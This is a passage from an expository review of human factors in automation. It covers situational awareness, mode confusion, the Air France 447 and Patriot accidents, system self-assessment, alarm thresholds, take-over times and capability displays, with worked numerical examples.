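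This need not contradict DeGuzman and Donmez's finding that owners knew no more than non-owners. Following the same people over time can detect a modest gain that a comparison between two groups would miss. Owners may also learn the limits they happen to meet and forget others. DeGuzman and Donmez recorded experience as how often owners used the system, so their data cannot distinguish a driver who uses it every day on one commute from one who uses it as often in rain, at night and on unfamiliar roads. To test Walker and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to compare drivers who have covered similar distances in different ranges of conditions. They would also need to agree on how to divide up the conditions, since "rain" could count as one condition or several.

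## Situational awareness of the system itself

A driver may have learned how often a system fails in glare and still not notice that the sun is shining into its camera. Psychologists call knowledge of what is happening now situational awareness. The best-known account, Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. A pilot coming in to land perceives the aircraft's height and speed, comprehends that it is too high, and projects that it will touch down too far along the runway. Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situational awareness.

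Situation awareness became prominent as an idea in aviation, and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, traced its spread into training, error analysis and design. Pilots had always needed to be aware of traffic, terrain and weather. Users of an autonomous system must also track the system itself, because its mode and its ability to sense can change during the task.

### The three levels applied to a machine

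Perception of a machine means knowing what mode it is in and what it is sensing. A driver with this level of awareness knows whether lane centring is on and that slush covers half the front camera.

Comprehension means knowing why the system acts as it does. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a search drone that detects mist and then flies lower and slower. The paper's interface displays the new height and speed and the reason for the change. An operator who saw only that the drone had slowed might suspect a weak battery and call it back.

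Projection means knowing what the system will do next and when it will no longer be able to do its task. Suppose the drone halves its height and speed. Its camera then covers a strip half as wide at half the pace, so it searches a quarter of the area per minute. A search planned for 20 minutes would take 80, which is probably longer than a small drone's battery lasts. An operator who foresees this can send a second drone before the first turns back.

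Projection often has to happen fast. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reviews 100 studies of autonomous ships and finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in hand-overs and emergencies. Someone who was only monitoring a ship then has to build all three levels of situational awareness at once. Early results cited in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) suggest that taking over a highly automated inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios.

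### Knowing in general and knowing now

Calibrated understanding is general and lasting, whereas situational awareness concerns the present and goes out of date within seconds. A user can have either without the other. A driver may know that fog blinds the cameras but not realise that they are blind now, perhaps because the fog is thin enough to see the tail lights ahead. Another may notice the message "front camera limited" as soon as it appears but not know that the car may no longer brake for a stationary lorry.

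The earlier worked example shows that the two gaps can be equally serious. In that example, the system succeeded in 99% of situations in clear weather and 75% in glare. Suppose a driver knows both figures but, with the sun already in the camera, thinks there is only a 10% chance that glare is affecting it. The driver's expectation for this moment is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 75% = 96.6%

This is about 22 percentage points too high. A driver who notices the glare at once but knows only the overall success rate of 97.4% makes an error of almost the same size. A warning light would help the driver who knows the figures, but would do little for the driver who notices the glare until they learned what the light implied.

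### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion occurs when a user believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its user did not expect. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the 1980s, reported that pilots' most common questions about cockpit automation were what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. These three questions correspond closely to Endsley's three levels.

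In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew used the same knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. A setting of "33" meant 3.3 degrees in angle mode, or roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed, but 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The aircraft descended at about the higher rate, and investigators considered a mix-up between the modes one of the most likely explanations.

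Users who are confused about a system's mode are not always surprised early enough for the surprise to be useful. At Strasbourg, for example, the aircraft was in cloud at night and did what its settings required. Users can also be surprised when they know the mode, as when a driver knows that cruise control is on but not that it may ignore stationary vehicles.

Changing conditions make mode confusion more likely because they can cause a system to change mode by itself. For example, a car may switch off lane centring when it can no longer detect the lane markings in heavy rain, but keep cruise control running. Because the speed stays the same, a driver on a straight road may not notice the change until the next bend.

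### The SAT model

If users need awareness of the machine, designers need to decide what it should show them. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the SAT model, which sorts this information into three levels. An "agent" here is a robot or program that acts with some independence. The researchers worked mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, and most of their examples are military.

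At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. One prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles shows a proposed route on a map as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it.

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. For example, an operator may wonder why a planning program picked a vehicle that is farther from the target. One design therefore makes icons larger for vehicles that can arrive sooner and varies their opacity according to how well their equipment suits the task. The operator can then see that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

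Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the predicted consequences of its plan and the likelihood that it will succeed.

The SAT levels borrow from Endsley's but describe what an interface offers rather than what a person knows. In Endsley's model, each level of awareness also builds on the one before, whereas an operator short of time may need only SAT levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust, since an interface that reveals an unreliable agent should reduce it. They also expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, and it takes experiments to establish whether a particular display is worth the added work.

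The 2014 model introduces uncertainty at level 3, where it applies to the agent's projections. But in one of the paper's own examples, a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers would already report at level 2 which information it lacks, such as where the terrain offers protection from enemy fire. For a system whose sensors degrade, there is a good case for reporting uncertainty from level 1, because marking a forecast "uncertain" does not help much if the user takes the sensor readings behind it as fact.

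### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked them and the measured speeds no longer agreed. Without a reliable speed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight control computers also changed from "normal law", in which they keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to a form of "alternate law", in which they do not. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.)

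The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them took over and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other said they had lost the speed readings, then read out the change to alternate law. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The probes gave valid readings again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

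The crew had some perception of the system's state, since they noticed the missing speeds within seconds, but they lacked comprehension. According to the investigators, they probably never understood that they were dealing with a "simple" loss of three sources of airspeed. They also failed at projection, because they did not anticipate that a climb at that height would soon lead to a stall.

The interface gave them little help with either. The computers had detected that the speed readings differed, and the check that triggered alternate law was designed to catch blocked probes. But the central display showed a rapid succession of messages that listed only the consequences, not the cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air.

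The flight director and the stall warning may also have misled the pilots. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. Once it returned in a different mode, with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and neither pilot called out the change. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the wing-angle data as invalid. Later in the fall, lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the data valid and set the warning off again.

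Training had not prepared the pilots for this situation. All three had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous year, but it did not include the many messages they faced over the Atlantic. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, where they expected the warning, and had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

The investigators also thought that the pilot flying might have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. If he did, his understanding was right for normal law, in which he had almost always flown, but he was unaware that the aircraft was no longer in it.

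### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an air defence system whose software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and can recommend or carry out an attack. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootings to a mix of human and machine failures.

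The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the missile destroyed it. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry found the immediate cause was that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had followed its rules for self-defence. One contributory factor was a failure of the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly.

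The operators had about a minute to decide. They could perceive how the software had classified the object, but they seem not to have understood why it had done so or how often it would be wrong. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered types from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was thought to have. An aircraft descending towards its base without an IFF reply could meet them.

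A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It judged the displays, software and protocol poorly suited to the conditions of that war. The full report is classified, and the published summary does not describe what the crews knew about the classification rules, so their lack of comprehension is inferred from their training and equipment.

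The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software classified all nine missiles correctly but mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then produce about four false "missile" labels and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of the labels would be wrong. If 500 missiles had arrived among 1,000 friendly sorties, false labels would have been very rare at the same error rate. An operator trained for heavy missile attacks would have good reason to trust the label and could not tell from the label itself that it had become less reliable.

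Batteries also had poor awareness of their surroundings. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters, and that IFF had already performed badly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and supporting this with new software, displays and training. Without those changes, more control might have achieved little, because an operator who sees only the label "missile" has no grounds for overruling it.

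### Is "lost awareness" an explanation?

Once the outcome is known, it is easy to say which level of awareness a crew lacked. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more generally that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into parts that researchers can examine. The reasoning easily becomes circular: the crew crashed because they had lost awareness, and the evidence that they had lost it is the crash. Dekker later added that "loss of situation awareness" can be used to blame operators, by comparing what they knew with what an investigator considers important afterwards.

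Air France 447 gives this objection some support. After a number of accidents and other events, an internal safety review at the airline named situational awareness, decision-making and crew cooperation as the leading causes, and described the three as inseparable. A designer can do little with causes that nobody can tell apart, but can work on the missing message about the speeds, which can be described without mentioning awareness. Crews in earlier incidents with blocked probes had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and many had dismissed the stall warning as irrelevant. This suggests the problem lay more in the aircraft and the training than in a lapse by two individuals.

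Endsley replied in 2015 that researchers can measure awareness objectively, during a task and separately from its outcome. Awareness is distinct from performance, since people with good awareness sometimes perform badly and people with poor awareness are sometimes lucky. In her view, an investigator who finds that awareness was missing should then ask what the displays and training provided. She also denied that her levels of awareness form a strict sequence, since people use expectations about what comes next to decide where to look.

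Her reply is convincing for experiments, in which researchers can ask participants what they know before anything goes wrong. It is weaker for accidents, because investigators have to reconstruct the crew's awareness from recordings. In the two cases above, the three levels help sort the evidence about displays and training, but they do not explain why trained people missed what they did.

### Probing awareness during a task

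Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures situation awareness in a simulator. The researcher stops the simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers. For a car's automation, the questions might be whether lane centring is on, why the car has just slowed, and whether it would brake for a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead. The score is the share of correct answers, which the researcher can report separately for each level of situation awareness.

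Critics of the method object that stopping interrupts the task and that blank screens turn the questions into a memory test. A pilot may forget a setting but know exactly where to find it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) therefore leaves the displays on and measures how quickly people answer. However, a busy participant may answer slowly despite being well aware of the situation.

Participants can also rate their own awareness, which is easy to do and works outside a simulator. But people cannot report what they did not notice. If asked ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of the Air France pilots might have rated his awareness as fair.

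Another approach is to stage an event that only an aware person would handle correctly. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions with several drones, including one in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and began following it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them, even though the interface explained each one.

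Timing matters particularly when researchers want to know whether users notice a degraded state. If the camera is impaired for 5% of a drive, on average only one of 20 randomly timed stops will fall in that period, and a driver who always answers that the camera is fine will score 95%. Researchers therefore need to schedule enough stops during degraded states and score them separately. If they also ask before the drive how well the system works in fog, they can distinguish a driver who did not notice the fog's effect on the camera from one who noticed it but did not know what it meant.

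## How a system detects its own limits and warns of them

An interface can show only what the system has computed about itself. On Air France 447, the computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, so a better display could have shown the crew the disagreement. A car in fog may have no comparable information to display, because its software doesn't estimate how far away it can currently detect an obstacle.

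Self-assessment is a system's own estimate of how well it can perform its task in current or upcoming conditions. Some methods check the sensors, some check the images the software receives, and others predict the outcome of the whole task.

### Checking sensors and visibility

The simplest method is a health check, in which the software confirms that each sensor delivers data on time, that its temperature and voltage are within limits, and that its readings are physically possible. The software can also look for readings that should change but don't. If a patch of the camera image stays the same for several seconds while the car is moving, something is probably stuck to the lens.

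Health checks find broken cables, frozen images and mud, but they miss fog because it doesn't damage any part. Monitoring a robot's "vitals" gives a snapshot of its condition but does not predict whether the degradation will affect the outcome of its task, as Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) point out in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*.

To detect fog, the software has to estimate visibility. One way is to compare the contrast of similar objects at different distances. Suppose, as an illustration, that lane markings 20 m ahead have a contrast of 0.50 and identical markings 60 m ahead have a contrast of 0.20. Contrast in fog falls as exp(−αd), where d is distance, so

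α = ln(0.50 / 0.20) / 40 ≈ 0.023 per metre

Visibility (the 5% contrast distance) is 3.0/α, or about 130 m.

This method needs comparable objects at known distances, and worn paint at 60 m would look the same to the software as fog. It also measures the air only as far as the second marking, so it would miss a dense bank of fog at 100 m. And visibility is not the same as detection range, because the detection software may stop finding pedestrians well before they fade from the image. (The US investigation of Tesla's camera-based system concerns how well it detects reduced visibility.)

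A third method is to compare the readings of different sensors. If the camera shows an empty lane and the radar detects an obstacle at 60 m, one of them is wrong. With two sensors the software cannot tell which, but with three it can use the majority reading. The check on Air France 447 worked because ice affected the three speed probes differently. If the ice had blocked all three in the same way, their readings could have agreed and the check would have missed the fault.

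Comparing sensor readings works best when the sensors deteriorate in different conditions. Fog, for example, degrades a camera more than a radar. Comparison also produces false alarms, because radar sometimes registers ghost targets that create disagreements even when the camera is working perfectly.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Even with working sensors and clear air, perception software can also fail if the scene is unlike its training images. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes two ways to detect this in DroneResponse, a system of small drones for emergency missions.

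The first method is to run the same image through the vision model several times, each time with a different random part of the model switched off. If the answers vary widely, the model is uncertain. This catches ambiguous or noisy images. But Abraham and colleagues note that a model can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from those in its training data, so the runs may all give the same wrong answer.

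A second way for a system to detect its limits is to compare the scene directly with the training data. A classifier tags each image with attributes such as rain, snow and light level. If a drone is flying in snow and hardly any training images show snow, the software lowers its estimate of the model's reliability, even if the model's own confidence score is high. This method misses any attribute the designers did not list, so a classifier with tags for rain and snow may miss smoke.

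Abraham and colleagues propose converting the result into three grades: no intervention needed, possible intervention, and intervention required. They also propose smoothing it so that the grade does not flicker with every change in the image. They leave the full implementation to future work.

Software can produce signs of its own unreliability that nobody uses. Abraham and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. It had detected her six seconds before the crash and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Three labels for one object in a few seconds are good evidence that the classification is unreliable, but Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator.

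### Predicting success at the task

Someone who sends out a robot mainly wants to know whether it will succeed. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that people are good at inferring what other people can do, but that this skill does not carry over to machines, which fail in different ways. They propose that the machine compute its own "self-confidence" from five factors:

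- whether it has interpreted the user's instructions as intended
- how well its model of the world matches reality
- how good its planning method is
- how likely its plan is to meet the user's standard
- how it performed on similar tasks in the past

They work out detailed computations only for the planning method and the expected outcome. The outcome computation relies on simulation. Suppose a delivery robot should arrive within 60 seconds, and its software simulates the trip ten times. The robot arrives 10 seconds early in eight runs and 20 seconds late in two. Weighting each margin by its probability gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the early runs and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the late ones, a ratio of 2 (leaving out a small correction). The software converts this ratio into a score and then into a phrase such as "good confidence".

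The score differs from a success rate because it also depends on how late the robot is. If the two late runs were each 40 seconds late, the ratio would fall to 1, although the robot would still arrive on time in 80% of the runs. A user who takes "fair confidence" to mean even odds could badly misjudge how often the robot arrives on time.

A prediction made before the task also goes out of date, for instance when debris falls across the route. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir therefore designed a method that updates it:

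1. Before setting off, the robot simulates the trip, stores the positions it expects at each moment and reports its confidence.
2. Every second, it compares its measured position with the expected one and computes a surprise index. This is the total probability of all positions less likely than the measured one. If the robot should be 5 m along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 m, a measurement of 5.5 m gives an index of 0.62 and a measurement of 7 m gives 0.05.
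3. If the index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the trip again, including any obstacles it has found.
4. It reports its new confidence to the supervisor.

In 20 simulated drives per condition, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model of the world included a patch of ground that halved its speed, 0.16 when the model left the patch out, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path. Computing the index took 0.003 seconds, but each new round of simulations took about 46 seconds, and the robot was supposed to drive for no more than 60 seconds. A car on a motorway could not stop and wait for the result as a ground robot can.

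The method detects a mismatch only in the quantities its designers chose to monitor, here the robot's coordinates. If the camera clouded over but the robot kept to its path and schedule, the index would stay high.

A robot can also learn its limits from people's reactions. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy, from none to unsupervised. The feedback it receives can be approval, disapproval, an override or no reaction. The robot predicts which feedback each action would bring and plans the way to its goal with the lowest total penalty, where human help adds to the penalty. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) adds the condition that every action in the plan must use a level of autonomy the robot is allowed to use for that action in that state.

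This approach can detect limits that no designer foresaw, but only if the supervisor notices the failures. It also distinguishes only the conditions included in the robot's description of the world. If that description has no entry for fog, the robot will apply approvals from clear days to foggy ones.

### What users do with a robot's self-assessment

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people recruited online had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Most of the map was dark until the robot explored it. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move.

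In some tasks, the robot first reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants this report came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others it was random. In the remaining tasks, participants saw no report.

Participants failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none. The paper calls the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22, but its reported test result and number of tasks imply a value of about 0.15, usually considered small. Aborts also became more common when the robot gave a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborts instead of successes. That is still an improvement if the robot is expensive. Trust scores did not rise significantly.

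Participants did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence. However, they tended to follow the robot's reports whether or not the reports were accurate, so a poor self-assessment could lead people to make the wrong choice.

A newer study suggests that even accurate estimates have a limited effect on users' predictions. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each person considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. They saw different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its actual success rate on a similar task, and a failure from that similar task. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed and then watched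 a video of it succeeding or failing. The estimates were real test results, so they were more accurate than most robots' own estimates would be.

Only the estimated success rate made participants' predictions significantly more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right more often, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

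Participants valued the other information too. In the questionnaire afterwards, 71% agreed that a failure from a similar task was useful, and several wanted to know how bad a failure would be. One participant in a smaller in-person study worried about a soup can landing on a ceramic floor, which a success rate does not address. (For software agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and may mislead users.)

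### Choosing a warning threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and the designer has to decide how high it must be before the user gets a warning. The following example is illustrative. A car's visibility is degraded in 1% of minutes. Its monitor catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 are degraded and 9,900 are not, so there are

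0.90 × 100 = 90 true warnings and 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 false ones

Only 90 of the 288 warnings, or about 31%, are true, even though the monitor is right in about 98% of all minutes. The share of true warnings depends on how common the real event is, as with Patriot's missile labels. In a foggy region where 20% of minutes are degraded, about 92% of the same monitor's warnings would be true.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more degraded minutes. The table shows this trade-off over 10,000 minutes, assuming the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in clear and degraded minutes.

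| Threshold | True warnings | False warnings | Degraded minutes missed | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98 | 990 | 2 | 9% |
| As in the example | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| Strict | 78 | 50 | 22 | 61% |
| Very strict | 68 | 20 | 32 | 77% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed minute is 20 times as bad as a false warning, the threshold in the example has the lowest weighted total of errors of the four, at 198 + 20 × 10 = 398. If a missed minute is only five times as bad, the strict threshold is best. A monitor may therefore be set correctly even if most of its warnings are false, as long as the user still responds to them.

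### The cry-wolf effect and graded alarms

After many false alarms, users may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Participants worked on one task while alarms of differing reliability interrupted them. For about 90% of participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share they expected to be true.

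If drivers behaved this way and could not tell true warnings from false ones, a stricter threshold could be safer even though it misses more. A driver would respond to about 28 true warnings (31% of 90) with the threshold in the example, and about 52 (77% of 68) with the very strict one.

Frequent false alerts do not always make people less likely to respond to true ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts at five US air traffic control centres. About 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to true ones. A controller can check an alert against the traffic on the screen, whereas a driver who gets the warning "camera limited" can look for fog but cannot see what the camera is missing.

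Designers can also use a likelihood alarm, which grades each warning by how likely it is to be true. Suppose the car in the example shows a red warning when the score passes the very strict threshold, and an amber one when it passes only the original threshold. In 10,000 minutes there would be 88 red warnings, of which 68 (77%) would be true, and 200 amber ones, of which 22 (11%) would be true. The monitor is no better than before, but the driver now knows to respond immediately to a red warning and to glance at the road after an amber one.

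Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* in 1988. In their experiment, people tracked a target while monitoring a set of numbers, and the graded alarms helped them divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better at both tasks.

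These laboratory tasks had frequent alarms, whereas a driver may see a degradation warning once a month and forget what amber means. Grading also gives users a reason to ignore the lower grade. In the example, a driver who ignored every amber warning would miss 22 degraded minutes that the monitor had detected, in addition to the 10 it had missed.

### The time budget of a hand-over request

A hand-over request is a signal for the user to take back control from the system. The time budget is the time between the request and the system's limit, for example a collision or the end of the lane markings. In that time, the driver has to notice the request, look up, understand the situation, choose a response, and move their hands and feet to the controls.

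*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers about 82 m in 2.72 seconds.

The take-over time ends when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, so the total stopping distance also includes the braking that follows. In the earlier stopping example, braking from 30 m/s took 75 m, which makes the total about 157 m. A car that detects an obstacle at 160 m and immediately asks an average driver to take over would stop about 3 m short of it. If fog has cut the detection distance to 70 m, the car reaches the obstacle in 2.3 seconds, before the average driver has touched the controls.

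A request triggered by the obstacle is therefore useless in that fog. The system has to assess its own sensing and warn when it deteriorates, before an obstacle appears. This assessment also takes time. If the monitor waits for three seconds of poor readings to avoid a false alarm, the car travels another 90 m.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies. Holding a device such as a phone delayed drivers' responses by 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 40 m. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though this result comes from five or fewer studies.

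Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. The longest average in their data, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow response may thus be more careful than a fast one, which may involve dangerously hard braking or steering.

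Average take-over times may be shorter on real roads than in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. They see the shorter average as a difference between real cars and simulators, but it may also reflect who was driving. Manufacturers' test drivers are trained to watch the road and expect to intervene, unlike a commuter reading a message.

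Average take-over times are a poor guide to a safe time budget because their distribution has a long tail of slow responses. In one study that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would need 6.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 185 m. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, and caution against using their results to set safe time budgets.

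Liang and colleagues report that a very long budget has drawbacks too, because drivers who see nothing wrong yet may take the early request for a false alarm. They suggest predicting the take-over time and adding a buffer, so that the budget suits the driver and the situation. This could help, but the prediction would need information about the driver, such as whether they are holding a phone, as well as about the road.

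Drivers don't always get a request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that in level 2 cars, which drivers must supervise throughout, drivers start many interventions without a signal from the car. In those cases the driver has to detect the system's limit unaided.

### When the fault also hides the blindness

The hardest case is a fault that disables both the system and the check on it. A visibility monitor that uses the front camera shares a lens with the pedestrian detector. If glare washes out the image, the monitor may have no lane markings to compare and produce no estimate. If the software treats a missing estimate as normal, the driver gets no warning. A weather classifier can fail similarly, tagging a scene as clear because the image is too poor to show the rain.

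Tests of self-assessment can easily leave out the case where a faulty sensor reports the values the system expects. In the experiments by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, the simulator gave the robot its exact position, and in the live tests external cameras tracked it. The robot could detect that it had strayed from its plan because its measurements were correct. If its position sensor had drifted but still reported the expected values, the surprise index would have stayed high and the robot would not have detected the error.

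A check that does not share the system's inputs or software can catch errors that the system misses. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) argues for such a check on drones that use language models to plan a search. A model that criticises its own plan can overlook the same things it overlooked when making the plan, so the proposed system adds a separate model that estimates where a lost person could be from the last known location, the elapsed time, the terrain and the person's profile. If the drone's plan conflicts with this estimate, the system refers the plan to a human operator.

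A car could use a map in a similar way. If the map shows a large road sign 80 m ahead and the camera does not find it, the camera's range is probably below 80 m. The software can then treat a missing detection as evidence of poor sensing instead of assuming that the road is empty. The check can mislead if someone has removed the sign or a lorry is hiding it, and the car may travel several kilometres without a sign to check.

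The user has to interpret the absence of a warning. In the worked example, the chance that visibility is degraded falls from 1% to about 0.1% when the monitor is silent. But this relies on the 90% catch rate, which engineers can measure only on degraded minutes that they have identified by some other means. If glare blinds both the camera and its monitor, and nobody included glare in the tests, the measured catch rate will still be 90%, even though the true rate in glare is zero. The driver then cannot rule out glare from the absence of a warning.

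## Displays that show how well the system can work now

Designers can display a system's self-assessment continuously, so that a driver, for example, can check whether the car's sensing has changed even when no warning has appeared. With warnings alone, the user cannot tell how close the system is to its limits until a monitor's score passes a threshold.

A display can be no more accurate than the system's assessment of itself, so if the system fails to detect glare, the display will still look reassuring. Even when the assessment is accurate, the designer has to decide what to show, in how much detail, through which sense, and whether to cover all of the system or only part of it.

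### Cause, effect or confidence

The car from the earlier stopping example illustrates these choices. It is travelling at 108 km/h and needs 90 m to stop. In clear air it can detect a stationary obstacle at 160 m, but fog has cut this distance to 70 m. Its driver, who must be ready to take over, is reading a message.

| What the display shows | Example | What the driver learns | What the driver still has to work out |
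|---|---|---|---|
| The cause | "Fog" | Why the car is sensing worse | How much worse, and whether it matters at this speed |
| The effect | "Detects obstacles at 70 m, needs 90 m to stop" | The car is going too fast for its sensors | Why, and how long it will last |
| A summary | "Confidence 60%" | Something has become worse | What has become worse, and what to do about it |

A display that shows the word "fog" helps only a driver who knows what fog does to the sensors. "Glare" would hardly alarm the many drivers in DeGuzman and Donmez's survey who expected lane keeping to work in glare. But a driver can check a named cause by looking out of the window, and can't check a confidence score that way.

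The effect is closer to the decision the driver has to make. With a detection distance of 70 m, the highest safe speed is 94 km/h. A car that can work this out should probably slow down by itself, but a driver who doesn't know why it has slowed may press the accelerator.

In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) tested a display that let drivers see when the car was approaching the limit of what ACC could handle. ACC can brake only up to a limit, and whether that is enough depends on the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Suppose the limit is 3 m/s² and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. At 25 m, the car needs to brake at 10² / (2 × 25) = 2 m/s², which it can do. At 15 m, it needs 3.3 m/s², so the driver has to step in. The display combined the time gap, closing speed and time to collision in one shape that changed continuously.

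In simulated traffic, drivers with this display switched off cruise control before it reached its limit more often than drivers without the display. When the car did exceed its braking limit, the drivers with the display braked faster and had no collisions. Seppelt and Lee also simulated a sensor failure in rain. A display based on the sensor's readings is likely to help less in that case, because the readings may be wrong.

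*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, a US Army report (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), describes a map that shades the area each drone can search before its battery runs low. A red line marks the part of a drone's route that it cannot reach. The map shows the effect of the battery level, so the operator does not have to convert a percentage into distance.

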